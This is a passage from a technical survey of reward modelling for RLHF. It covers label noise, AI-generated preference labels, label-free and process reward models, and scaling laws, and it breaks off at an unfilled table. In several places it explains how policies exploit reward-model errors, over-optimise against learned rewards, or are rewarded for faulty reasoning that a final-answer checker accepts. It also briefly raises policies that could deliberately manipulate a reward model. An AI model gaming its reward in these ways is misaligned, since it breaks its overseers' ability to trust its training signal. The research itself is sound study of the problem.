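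The disagreement seems to be partly about what makes a pair uncertain. A pair may be uncertain because the judge finds the two answers equally good, in which case the label is close to random. It may also be uncertain because the reward model has not yet learned which answer the judge prefers, which a label can show it. The two versions of "positive" above are a near-tie, and the model can learn little from them. Melikidze and colleagues attribute their own result to noise, since pairs with a clear difference in quality give the model a cleaner signal.

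Developers can also choose who labels each comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the problem as choosing a comparison and an annotator together, because the value of a label depends on the annotator's expertise. The software company could send only suspected concurrency bugs to the engineers with profilers and leave the rest to ordinary reviewers.

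### Better labels or more labels

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in common public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, the rate that random labelling would produce. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, the number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong and 100 when 45% are.

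Slower labelling can therefore be cheaper. Suppose reviewers get 45% of difficult pairs wrong when they spend three minutes on each, but 10% wrong when they spend thirty. Each careful label takes ten times as long, but the company needs only 1/64 as many, so the total hours fall to about a sixth. If the quick error rate were 15%, the company would need about a quarter fewer careful labels than quick ones, and the careful labels would take more than seven times as many hours in total.

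However, real errors are spread unevenly. According to the same paper on noisy preferences, complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so the error rate can be low on average but high on the hardest work. The random labels in the test by Aouad and colleagues were a milder case, because most of the changed labels would have been on near-ties, where preferring the wrong answer does little harm.

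More labels also can't average out errors that labellers share. Lambert lists several, including judging an answer by its opening words, favouring longer answers and rewarding flattery.

Another option is to get more information from each label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on labels that record how strongly the judge prefers an answer. These graded labels greatly reduced the number of confident mistakes, which matter most in reinforcement learning because a policy can learn to exploit a high score given to a bad answer. Whether graded labels save labour depends on how much longer people take to give them.

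Developers can also discard labels after buying them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that better-written prompts tended to have higher-scoring preferred answers, and suggests keeping only pairs with good prompts and a consistent ordering. Such filtering may improve the reward model, but people have already worked on the rejected labels. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data is never used in a final model. Counting only the labels used in training can therefore substantially understate the human labour behind a reward model.

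## Replacing human labels with other sources of judgement

Developers who need more preference labels than people can supply can, for example, ask a second language model to compare the answers, or treat the real ending of a web page as better than a mismatched one. These substitutes usually cost far less than reviewers' time, but they introduce new kinds of error. Most also depend on some human work, even when they are described as using "no human labels".

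### Preferences from a language model

With AI feedback, a language model compares the two answers in place of a person. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, which trains a chatbot to avoid harmful answers. People first write a list of principles, called the constitution. The chatbot answers harmful requests, criticises each answer using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the chatbot on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned chatbot then writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices become preference labels for training a reward model.

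The reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so the result couldn't show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) point this out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and compare the two kinds of label directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models.

The researchers gave their labelling model instructions and two candidate answers, and asked it to name the better one as "1" or "2". They recorded the probability it gave to each number, not just its choice. A label of 0.6 to 0.4, for example, marks the two answers as close. The labelling model sometimes favoured an answer because of its position, especially when they used a small model, so they asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. The model's choices were consistently closer to people's when it explained its reasoning before choosing.

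Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from a baseline policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a harmlessness test, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels, and 64% from the baseline. When the labelling model was no larger than the policy, raters still preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time.

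They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The gap has since widened to at least a hundredfold, as Lambert puts a human preference at about $1 or more and a model's at under $0.01. At those prices, the imaginary software company would pay at least $5,000 for 5,000 human labels or under $50 for AI ones. But the saving depends on the task. The contractors who compared clips of Atari games in 2017 cost about two-thirds of a cent per comparison ($36 for 5,500), so a model would have saved little. It could save a great deal on pairs that take engineers 48 hours to judge, provided it can judge them.

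Lambert also describes human preference data as noisy and AI preference data as biased. Buying more labels does not remove a bias, just as it does not remove errors that human labellers share. Reversing the order of the answers worked for position bias because the bias then favours the other answer. It does not work for length bias, because a labeller that prefers longer answers picks the same one in either order. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, both trained policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, though they still won after the researchers controlled for length.

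### People guiding machine labels

Developers can also use a small number of careful human labels to guide a much larger number of machine labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million and used them to train eight reward models ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and run code with a language model, but they made the final judgement. Their "gold" labels were mainly used to test the reward model. The model learned from "silver" labels, which language models produced after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled.

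The researchers repeated this process eight times, concentrating on the reward model's mistakes. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool for labelling. If the model gave the correct choice a probability of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight pairs. If it gave a higher probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. This stage produced about a million pairs.

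The second stage extended the process to tens of millions of pairs with no further human labelling. When the reward model's prediction matched a pair's existing label with high confidence, the researchers kept the pair without checking it again. They also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to help select the data.

The resulting models did well on fixed tests. One with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the data as well as its quantity. Some of that quality came from human labels that other groups had already paid for, because the unverified pool in the first stage included all the public pairs that people had originally labelled.

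The second stage could preserve a mistake that the first-stage model learned. If that model scores tidy code with a bug above correct code, its scores will match every public label with the same error, and those pairs will pass. The second reward model can catch the mistake only if the human-verified pairs include similar bugs.

### Comparisons from ordinary web pages

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made preference pairs without having humans or machines compare answers. They joined mathematical web pages into one stream of text, cut it into chunks of equal length, and split each chunk into a beginning and an ending. For each beginning, the real ending counts as the preferred answer and the endings of the other chunks in the batch count as rejected ones. A batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

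The researchers then trained the reward model on the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't stop scores from drifting or growing very large, so they added a penalty proportional to the square of each score. Without the penalty, over-optimisation was severe, and best-of-n accuracy on school maths problems peaked at a small n, then fell below the accuracy of picking answers at random. With the penalty, accuracy rose with n and then levelled off.

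Training used 11 million tokens (pieces of words), a tiny amount for a language model. It raised scores on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average and up to 16.1 points on mathematics. Scores on the safety questions also rose, by up to 5.4 points, although the training text was about mathematics.

These gains started from a low base. The best of the web-text models has 7 billion parameters and scored 57.0, while the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion, scored 61.3, and one with 8 billion scored 78.2. However, Fan and colleagues report that their models matched or beat strong supervised reward models of similar size when used to select answers to maths problems or to train a policy on them. A mediocre general score therefore need not make a reward model useless in its own subject. (POLAR, another way to pre-train reward models without preference labels, takes its comparisons from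 the outputs of different policies.)

The method produces much larger gains when the rejected endings are hard to tell from the real one. When splits could fall in the middle of a sentence, many chunks in a batch came from the same page, so the rejected endings were often on the same subject as the real one. When splits could fall only between sentences, the batches mixed unrelated passages, and the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8.

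In this method, the judgement comes from whoever wrote the web page. This judgement only establishes that an ending belongs with its beginning, not that it is correct. If a page contains a faulty proof, its false conclusion becomes the preferred answer.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tried a more controlled comparison for image captions. They took a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" and changed one detail, making the fence blue. The original caption is the preferred answer and the altered one is rejected. Both have the same author, style and length, so the reward model has to use the changed detail to tell them apart. A program built 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

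Reward models trained on less careful comparisons did badly. When the rejected captions all came from other images, the reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark. Li and colleagues also trained a reward model to prefer human captions over a model's captions for the same images. It scored below chance on the benchmark, and when choosing among several captions, it tended to pick ones describing things not in the image. Methods that have a model write the rejected answers run the same risk, because the reward model can learn who wrote an answer instead of which answer is right.

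### Checking the same work many times

An ordinary reward model scores only the whole solution, but a process reward model scores every step, so human labelling is particularly expensive. The best-known dataset, PRM800K, needed 800,000 human labels for about 12,000 maths problems.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) replaced human labels with repeated checks by a language model. The researchers took 8,000 maths problems and had one model write eight solutions to each. A second model, the verifier, checked every solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. For each solution, the researchers took the majority verdict on every step and kept one check that matched all of those verdicts. They then trained a reward model on the roughly 63,000 checks they had kept.

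The model was tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts have marked the first mistake. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it passes a correct one, so a model can't do well by passing everything. Training on a single check per solution gave 63.9, and training on the 16-check majority gave 67.5. Giving the verifier the known answer resulted in 66.4.

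Giving the verifier the known answer helped less than having it check repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues explain that the verifier relied too much on the answer. It passed flawed steps when a solution ended with the right number and rejected sound steps when the number was wrong. Repeated checking led by only 1.1 points, and that lead depended on a good verifier. With a smaller verifier, repeated checks reached 65.1. A developer who has the answers could also combine both methods.

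Majority voting makes a verifier return its usual verdict more consistently, even when that verdict is wrong. If a verifier is right about a step in 70% of its attempts, the majority of 16 attempts will be right about 95% of the time (settling ties at random). If it is right in only 40% of attempts, the majority will be right about 21% of the time. Voting therefore helps on steps that the verifier usually gets right and hurts on steps that it usually gets wrong. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict agreed with their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check, so steps where voting helped were much more common in that sample.

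Rahman and colleagues then used their reward models to train a policy. The best result, an average of 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, came from a generative reward model that explained its verdict on each step and had scored 65.7 on ProcessBench. Training on known answers gave 43.9%. Another of their reward models scored higher on ProcessBench, at 67.5, but the policy trained with it averaged only 44.1%.

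### Signals from the models themselves

Some methods replace a separate judge with probabilities or scores that a model already produces. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a maths solution and measure the probability a language model assigns to each sign. They score each step as the possible first mistake by multiplying the probability of a minus there by the probabilities of a plus after every earlier step.

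Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step one, 0.8 after step two and 0.3 after step three. A first mistake at step three then scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A solution with no mistake scores 0.22, a first mistake at step two scores 0.18, and one at step one scores 0.10. Step three has the highest score, so the method would label it as wrong.

The researchers put several solutions into one prompt, so that each solution and its markings served as an example for the next. The total score could be very high when every solution had its first mistake marked at the same step, regardless of where the real mistakes were, so they added a correction. They then trained a reward model to find the markings with the highest total score. It was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first mistake than the same language model judging each solution separately.

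When Gadetsky and colleagues used this model to train policies, the policies still exploited some of its errors, but less often and less severely than they exploited those of a process reward model trained on human labels. Training required little extra compute, taking about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the supervised version.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) trains a policy without a reward model, giving it more reward when a second language model assigns its answer a higher probability. The trained policies beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. Two language models judged these comparisons, so the results do not show that people would also prefer the trained policies.

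Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matched a policy trained on preference labels, but it won only 44% of those comparisons. They acknowledge that their reward measures whether an answer is unsurprising, not whether it is correct. A language model may assign a higher probability to a common misconception than to an unfamiliar truth.

Other methods train an existing reward model on its own judgements. One reason is that a policy's answers change during training, so a reward model trained on the old answers becomes less reliable. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, which updates the reward model on the policy's new answers. For each prompt, the reward model estimates the average score of the policy's answers. SAVE treats answers that score well above this estimate as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and leaves out the rest.

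SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. The policy improved more, with its win rate on one test of difficult prompts rising from 30.2% to 33.9%. No person labelled the new answers, but the reward model had first learned from ordinary preference pairs.

Wang and colleagues argue that the policy helps the reward model by finding answers that expose its errors. The policy does find such answers, but the reward model labels them itself. If it gives a confident wrong answer a score of 3 when the average is 2, SAVE will treat the answer as a good example and reinforce the mistake. The benchmark gains suggest that useful updates outweighed harmful ones in these experiments, but they don't show that the process would correct an error the policy had already learned to exploit.

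*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make self-training more stable by using a reward model's past verdicts as well as its current ones. The generative reward model judges each pair of answers eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 if it favours one answer and −1 if it favours the other. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the pair earlier in training. If the new average is −0.2 and the old one is 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the label still goes to the answer favoured earlier. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label.

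With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5, while reinforcement learning with labelled data reached 72.5. Liang and colleagues note that majority voting can produce a false consensus when a model's outputs are too similar. Past verdicts can keep a few unusual outputs from changing a label, but they don't protect against a mistake that the model has made all along.

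### Rewards from a checker

A program can check some work directly, without estimating what a judge would think. A verifiable reward might be 1 when a maths answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The program can reuse one known answer to grade any number of attempts, so the human labour per output quickly becomes very small.

A checker of this kind isn't a reward model in the usual sense, because it doesn't have to learn anything. But developers often combine the two. They can train a reward model on a checker's results, as they did for both of the 2025 scorers for code changes, and then use the model where no tests exist.

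People write the problems, answers and tests, and set up software so that the tests can run. Verifiable rewards cover only part of what developers want. Liu and colleagues point out that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. Lambert treats training on verifiable rewards as a separate stage from preference training, which he associates largely with style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

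Checkers make mistakes too, usually because they look at only part of the work. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. A checker that compares only final answers would give this full marks, and a policy trained on it could learn to cross out digits. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that rewards for final answers can reinforce faulty reasoning in this way, and a process reward model could mark the bad step wrong.

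This may partly explain why learned rewards sometimes did better than checkers even in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues reported 47.4% with a learned reward against 43.9% with a checker, and Gadetsky and colleagues found a 4% gain in accuracy over a verifiable reward with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Both results come from small models specialised in mathematics. A learned reward also gives the policy more errors to exploit, and longer training would give the policy more time to find them.

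### What "no human labels" leaves out

All the language models that supply these judgements learned from text that people wrote. Li and colleagues' caption scorer is an especially clear example of this dependence. To train the smallest version, they adjusted only 2,048 numbers on top of a 2-billion-parameter model that they left unchanged. Almost everything the scorer could recognise in an image or a sentence was already in that model, and training on the altered captions determined which of those features it rewarded.

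People also decide what counts as better. In Constitutional AI, they state this openly in the principles. In the caption study, the researchers chose to alter colours, numbers, sizes and positions, so the scorer learned to penalise those mistakes in particular. Even methods that don't use the answers to maths problems need someone to collect suitable problems.

Researchers who replace human labels often still use them to choose between versions of a method. Lee and colleagues picked the instructions for their labelling model by comparing its choices with human preferences, using 3,000 to 4,000 examples for each task. Rahman and colleagues used the expert-annotated ProcessBench to select the best way to combine repeated checks.

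The gains that Fan and colleagues report from web text are peaks during training, and they needed a labelled benchmark to find them. Different subjects also seem to peak at different times. When text was split only between sentences, each group of questions gained at least 1.7 points at its peak, but the overall average never gained more than 0.8. Without labelled tests, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, and any stopping point would have to serve every subject.

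The caption scorer also depended on labelled data for its most important setting. A language model processes its input in layers, and Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer the scorer reads. In one test, reading the chosen layer instead of the last one raised the score by 5.8 points. Changes to the training method, including using four times as many pairs, moved the score by at most 1.4 points.

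None of this prevents a reward model from being scalable in labelling cost, because a few thousand test labels are a fixed cost and the resulting model can score any number of outputs. But the developer has to be confident that a good score on the test means good results in use.

Li and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score often doesn't predict how well it does on other tests. They split their altered captions by whether another image model could detect the change, then trained a caption scorer on each half. The two scorers had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points in how well they spotted false details. They then used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, covering captions, maths and other questions about images. A model's rank on the benchmark didn't predict its rank in this test in either direction.

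They also used automatic checkers to label the mistakes in the policy's own captions, then retrained a scorer on those captions. Choosing captions with the new scorer reduced false details by 5.1 points on a standard measure, compared with the policy's ordinary captions. The new scorer did worse than the old one on every reward benchmark, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have rejected the more useful model.

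Benchmarks may be more informative for some kinds of reward model than others. An earlier study cited by Li and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between scores on one of these benchmarks and best-of-n accuracy for generative judges. Liu and colleagues found that, for text reward models, raising a score on the original RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

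If a fixed test can't show which reward model is better, developers have to examine what the policy produces. This takes either more human judgement or another automatic checker, which may depend on earlier labels. The caption study's measure of false details, for instance, compares each caption with a list of objects that people had marked in the image.

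## Compute and model size

A developer with more computing power can enlarge the reward model, train it for longer, spend more computation on each judgement, or optimise the policy harder against its scores. If the reward model scales with compute, reward quality should rise along a curve that developers can predict from smaller runs. Researchers have found such curves, mostly for how well a reward model predicts preferences on a fixed set of comparisons. That measure can keep improving while the policies trained with the reward model get no better, or get worse.

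### Optimising the policy harder

The curves that later work builds on date from 2022. Gao and colleagues tracked the gold evaluator's score as a policy moved away from its starting point, and fitted one formula to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means over-optimisation sets in sooner.

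In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 10,000 would raise the reward model's score further but lower the gold score slightly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own scores. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

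Gao and colleagues link α to the loss caused by noise in the reward model's score. If the noise varies as much across answers as true quality does, only about half of any gain in score is real, though quality still rises with the score. Worse errors appear when the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They think such errors cause most of the eventual fall in quality, which β captures.

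Retraining the reward model as the policy changes should reduce these later errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane. The reward model ranked the starting policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and true reward rose and then declined. Retraining it with more weight on examples near the current policy restored its accuracy there, and the third policy came close to the best possible. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a retrained reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

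A penalty on divergence did not help in their experiments. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The best stopping point also depends on the number of labels, because under the square-root-log law of Aouad and colleagues, the useful divergence budget grows with the logarithm of that number.

### A larger reward model

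As Gao and colleagues increased the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size, and only β changed. A developer could therefore use small reward models to predict the peak gold score with a larger one.

Suppose a larger reward model in the invented example lowers β by a fifth, to 0.16, and leaves α at 1. The peak gain rises by 25%, from 1.25 to about 1.56. To reach it, the policy has to generate about 47,000 answers per prompt instead of 1,400. But the gain is already 1.5 at 1,400 answers, so a developer who cannot generate more still gets about 80% of the improvement.

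With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to start improving, but they caution that some of OpenAI's internal results contradicted this. They also left out two reward models below 3 million parameters, which scored near chance and did not fit the trend.

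Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit a reward model's flaws sooner than one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, though the larger policy gained less because it started with a higher score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as a weak dependence on policy size and notes that the evidence covers only two sizes. It also cites a study of methods without a separate reward model, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

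Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capability. As *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* points out, efficient training increases the amount of text along with the number of parameters, so two models of the same size can differ a lot in capability. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves from their 2022 experiments may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which none of the policies they tested could do.

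### Longer training without new human labels

Training a reward model for longer on the same labels may not improve it. When Gao and colleagues trained on the same comparisons four times instead of once, the gold score did not change, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A developer who wants to spend more on training therefore needs many new comparisons.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, generate training comparisons automatically, so nobody has to decide which answer is better. Their method, POLAR, first trains a reward model to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. For each prompt, they take two answers from one model, using one as a reference, and a third answer from another model. The reward model scores each of the other two answers alongside the reference, and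 the Bradley-Terry loss pushes up the score of the answer from the same model as the reference.

People rank three answers to a prompt at the fine-tuning stage. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second above the third. When developers later train a policy, they give the reward model a reference answer from a person or a strong language model, and it scores the policy's answers against that reference.

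The idea comes from a standard result about reinforcement learning. If training subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the reward r, the best policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy's probability. Solving for the reward gives:

r = λ log(π*/π₀) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The reward for an answer therefore depends on how much more likely the ideal policy is to give it than the starting policy. A scorer that could recognise the ideal policy's answers could in principle supply this reward. A real scorer has only one reference answer for comparison, and it might learn to detect a model's style instead of the quality of its answers. The caption scorer in the previous section failed this way when it learned to detect who had written a caption. POLAR's fine-tuning stage guards against this by taking all three ranked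 answers from the same policy.

Dou and colleagues trained five reward models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted power laws to their validation loss L, where N is the number of parameters and C the training compute:

L = 0.9 · N^−0.0425

L = 2.4 · C^−0.0342

The formulas for parameters and compute both fit very well, with an R² of about 0.99. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 9%, and ten times as much compute cuts it by about 8%. Taken at face value, the parameter formula gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at a billion, while guessing would give 0.69.

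These curves describe the first stage of training, so they measure how well the model tells policies apart. Dou and colleagues trained policies to test whether better discrimination also makes a better reward. Their reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well. When used to train Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller one raised the policy's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 52.7, and the larger one raised it to 56.3. The gap was smaller for three other policies, between 0.5 and 2 points.

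POLAR reward models trained without the first stage still predicted preferences well but trained worse policies. With InternLM3 8B as the policy and a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, skipping that stage lowered the average score from 62.6 to 59.5. Removing the reference answers as well lowered it to 57.6, so the references account for some of POLAR's advantage over conventional reward models, which don't use them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references left the policy at 56.4, about where it started, so copying them does not explain the gain.

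### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took their comparisons from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs, which they used to train models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They then measured the loss on three groups of tests as training went on:

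| Type of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: polished answers with planted errors, or off the point | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: coding, maths, knowledge and following instructions | No improvement on any test | Falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Loss falls throughout |
| Subjective: preferences of people or GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

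The number of votes grew along with the compute, so the losses fell partly because there were more human labels. Comparing models trained on the same votes isolates the effect of size. A developer who had tried only the smallest model would have concluded from the objective tests that more training was useless. The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which a curve fitted to the earlier part of the run would not have predicted.

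Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests reward style. They measured each answer's length and its use of lists, headings and bold type, then estimated how well the reward model predicted preferences after controlling for these features. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective tests, but it still did not improve with more training.

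The reward models relied less on style as training continued. Early on, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the 57% figure and left the 82% figure about the same. A judge who likes long answers would see this as a decline. However, controlling for style made hardly any difference on the test that trained annotators labelled, where the loss was also flat, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

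How much training seems worthwhile also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues used the models to pick the best of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose grading instructions call for concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the grader tends to favour longer answers, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

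Training on the votes also helped models that were then fine-tuned on conventional preference data. With about 7,000 preference pairs, it raised the largest model's accuracy on one coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on the same test only from 72.2% to 73.5%.

### What a falling validation loss measures

Validation loss is the reward model's training loss measured on comparisons it has not trained on. A lower loss means the model predicts the recorded choices better, but it may still prefer the same answers as before. For example, if the probability it gives the recorded choice in one pair rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the loss on that pair drops from 0.36 to 0.11, but best-of-n sampling would still choose the same answer from the pair.

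Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. They found weak evidence for this among reward models that shared an architecture, a gold evaluator and a starting policy. Comparisons across reward models with different origins give it less support.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name and tests whether its scores predict how good a policy is after reinforcement learning. Among weak reward models, a higher score roughly predicted a better policy, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained similarly good policies. Top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they were built on a different base model from it. Benchmark accuracy may therefore be useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less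 useful for choosing among decent ones.

In *CodeScaler*, for example, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on programming problems using a reward model from the Skywork series, which did so well on fixed tests in the previous section. The policy averaged 29.3 on four coding benchmarks, compared with 37.0 when its reward came from running software tests. On a larger set of 44,000 problems, training with the Skywork model eventually collapsed.

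Zhu and colleagues then built their own reward model, which brought the average on the original problems to 38.6. They trained it on programs that a policy had written at different stages of reinforcement learning, so its training data covered the range of programs it would later score. They also gave zero reward to any program with invalid syntax and a positive reward to all others. Without this rule, a reward model may give a high score to broken code that looks plausible, whereas a test would fail it.

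Static accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do little harm to a policy's training and a few even help it. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predicted the policy's results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### More computation for each judgement

An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, which can vary between attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) use this variation to improve the judgement in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. (Their team is separate from the one behind the Skywork models.) The main version of their reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters.

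Given a prompt and one or more answers, DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles for judging them, which might include accuracy for a factual question or originality for a poem. It then critiques each answer using those principles and finally scores each one from 1 to 10.

The principles only help if they are good. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, it scored 77.8%. Gemma 2 27B, the model they built on, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions. This filtering requires knowing the correct verdicts, so they trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles in the first place.

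Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers sample several judgements of each example from existing models and discard those that disagree with the known preference. They also drop examples that are too easy, meaning every judgement was correct. If a model rarely gets an example right, they can show it which answer is best and have it write a judgement to match. These hinted judgements sometimes skip the real reasoning, which is one reason for a second stage. In the second stage, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles and critiques and receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

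When scoring new answers, DeepSeek-GRM judges them several times in parallel, with the answers in a different order each time, and adds up the scores. The totals allow finer distinctions than a single judgement. Suppose one judgement gives two code changes 7 points each. Four judgements might give the first change 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the second 7, 6, 7 and 6, which breaks the tie with totals of 29 and 26. Each judgement can also apply different principles. A second model, the meta reward model, estimates whether each judgement's principles and critique are sound, and its estimates guide how the scores are combined.

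Liu and colleagues compared up to 32 judgements per question from the smaller model with single judgements from models of up to 671 billion parameters. They report that repeating the smaller model's judgement worked better than using a larger model. This could suit a developer whose hardware lacks the memory to run a very large model, but 32 judgements take about 32 times as much computation as one, and the researchers acknowledge that efficiency is a problem. As seen earlier with ScalePRM, voting also only reinforces a verifier's usual verdict when that verdict is wrong.

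### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

DeepSeek-GRM's results measure accuracy on benchmarks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before its verdict also trains a better policy, and found that it usually did not.

The study's gold evaluator was a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written short stories from Reddit to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It was then used to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. An answer-only judge names the better story immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out its thinking first.

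They then trained policies with online DPO. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy becomes more likely to write stories like it. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and training skips pairs where its two verdicts cancel out. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories, which the gold evaluator later compared to produce Elo ratings.

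The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings:

| Policy size (billions) | Judge size (billions) | Answer-only lead at peak, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
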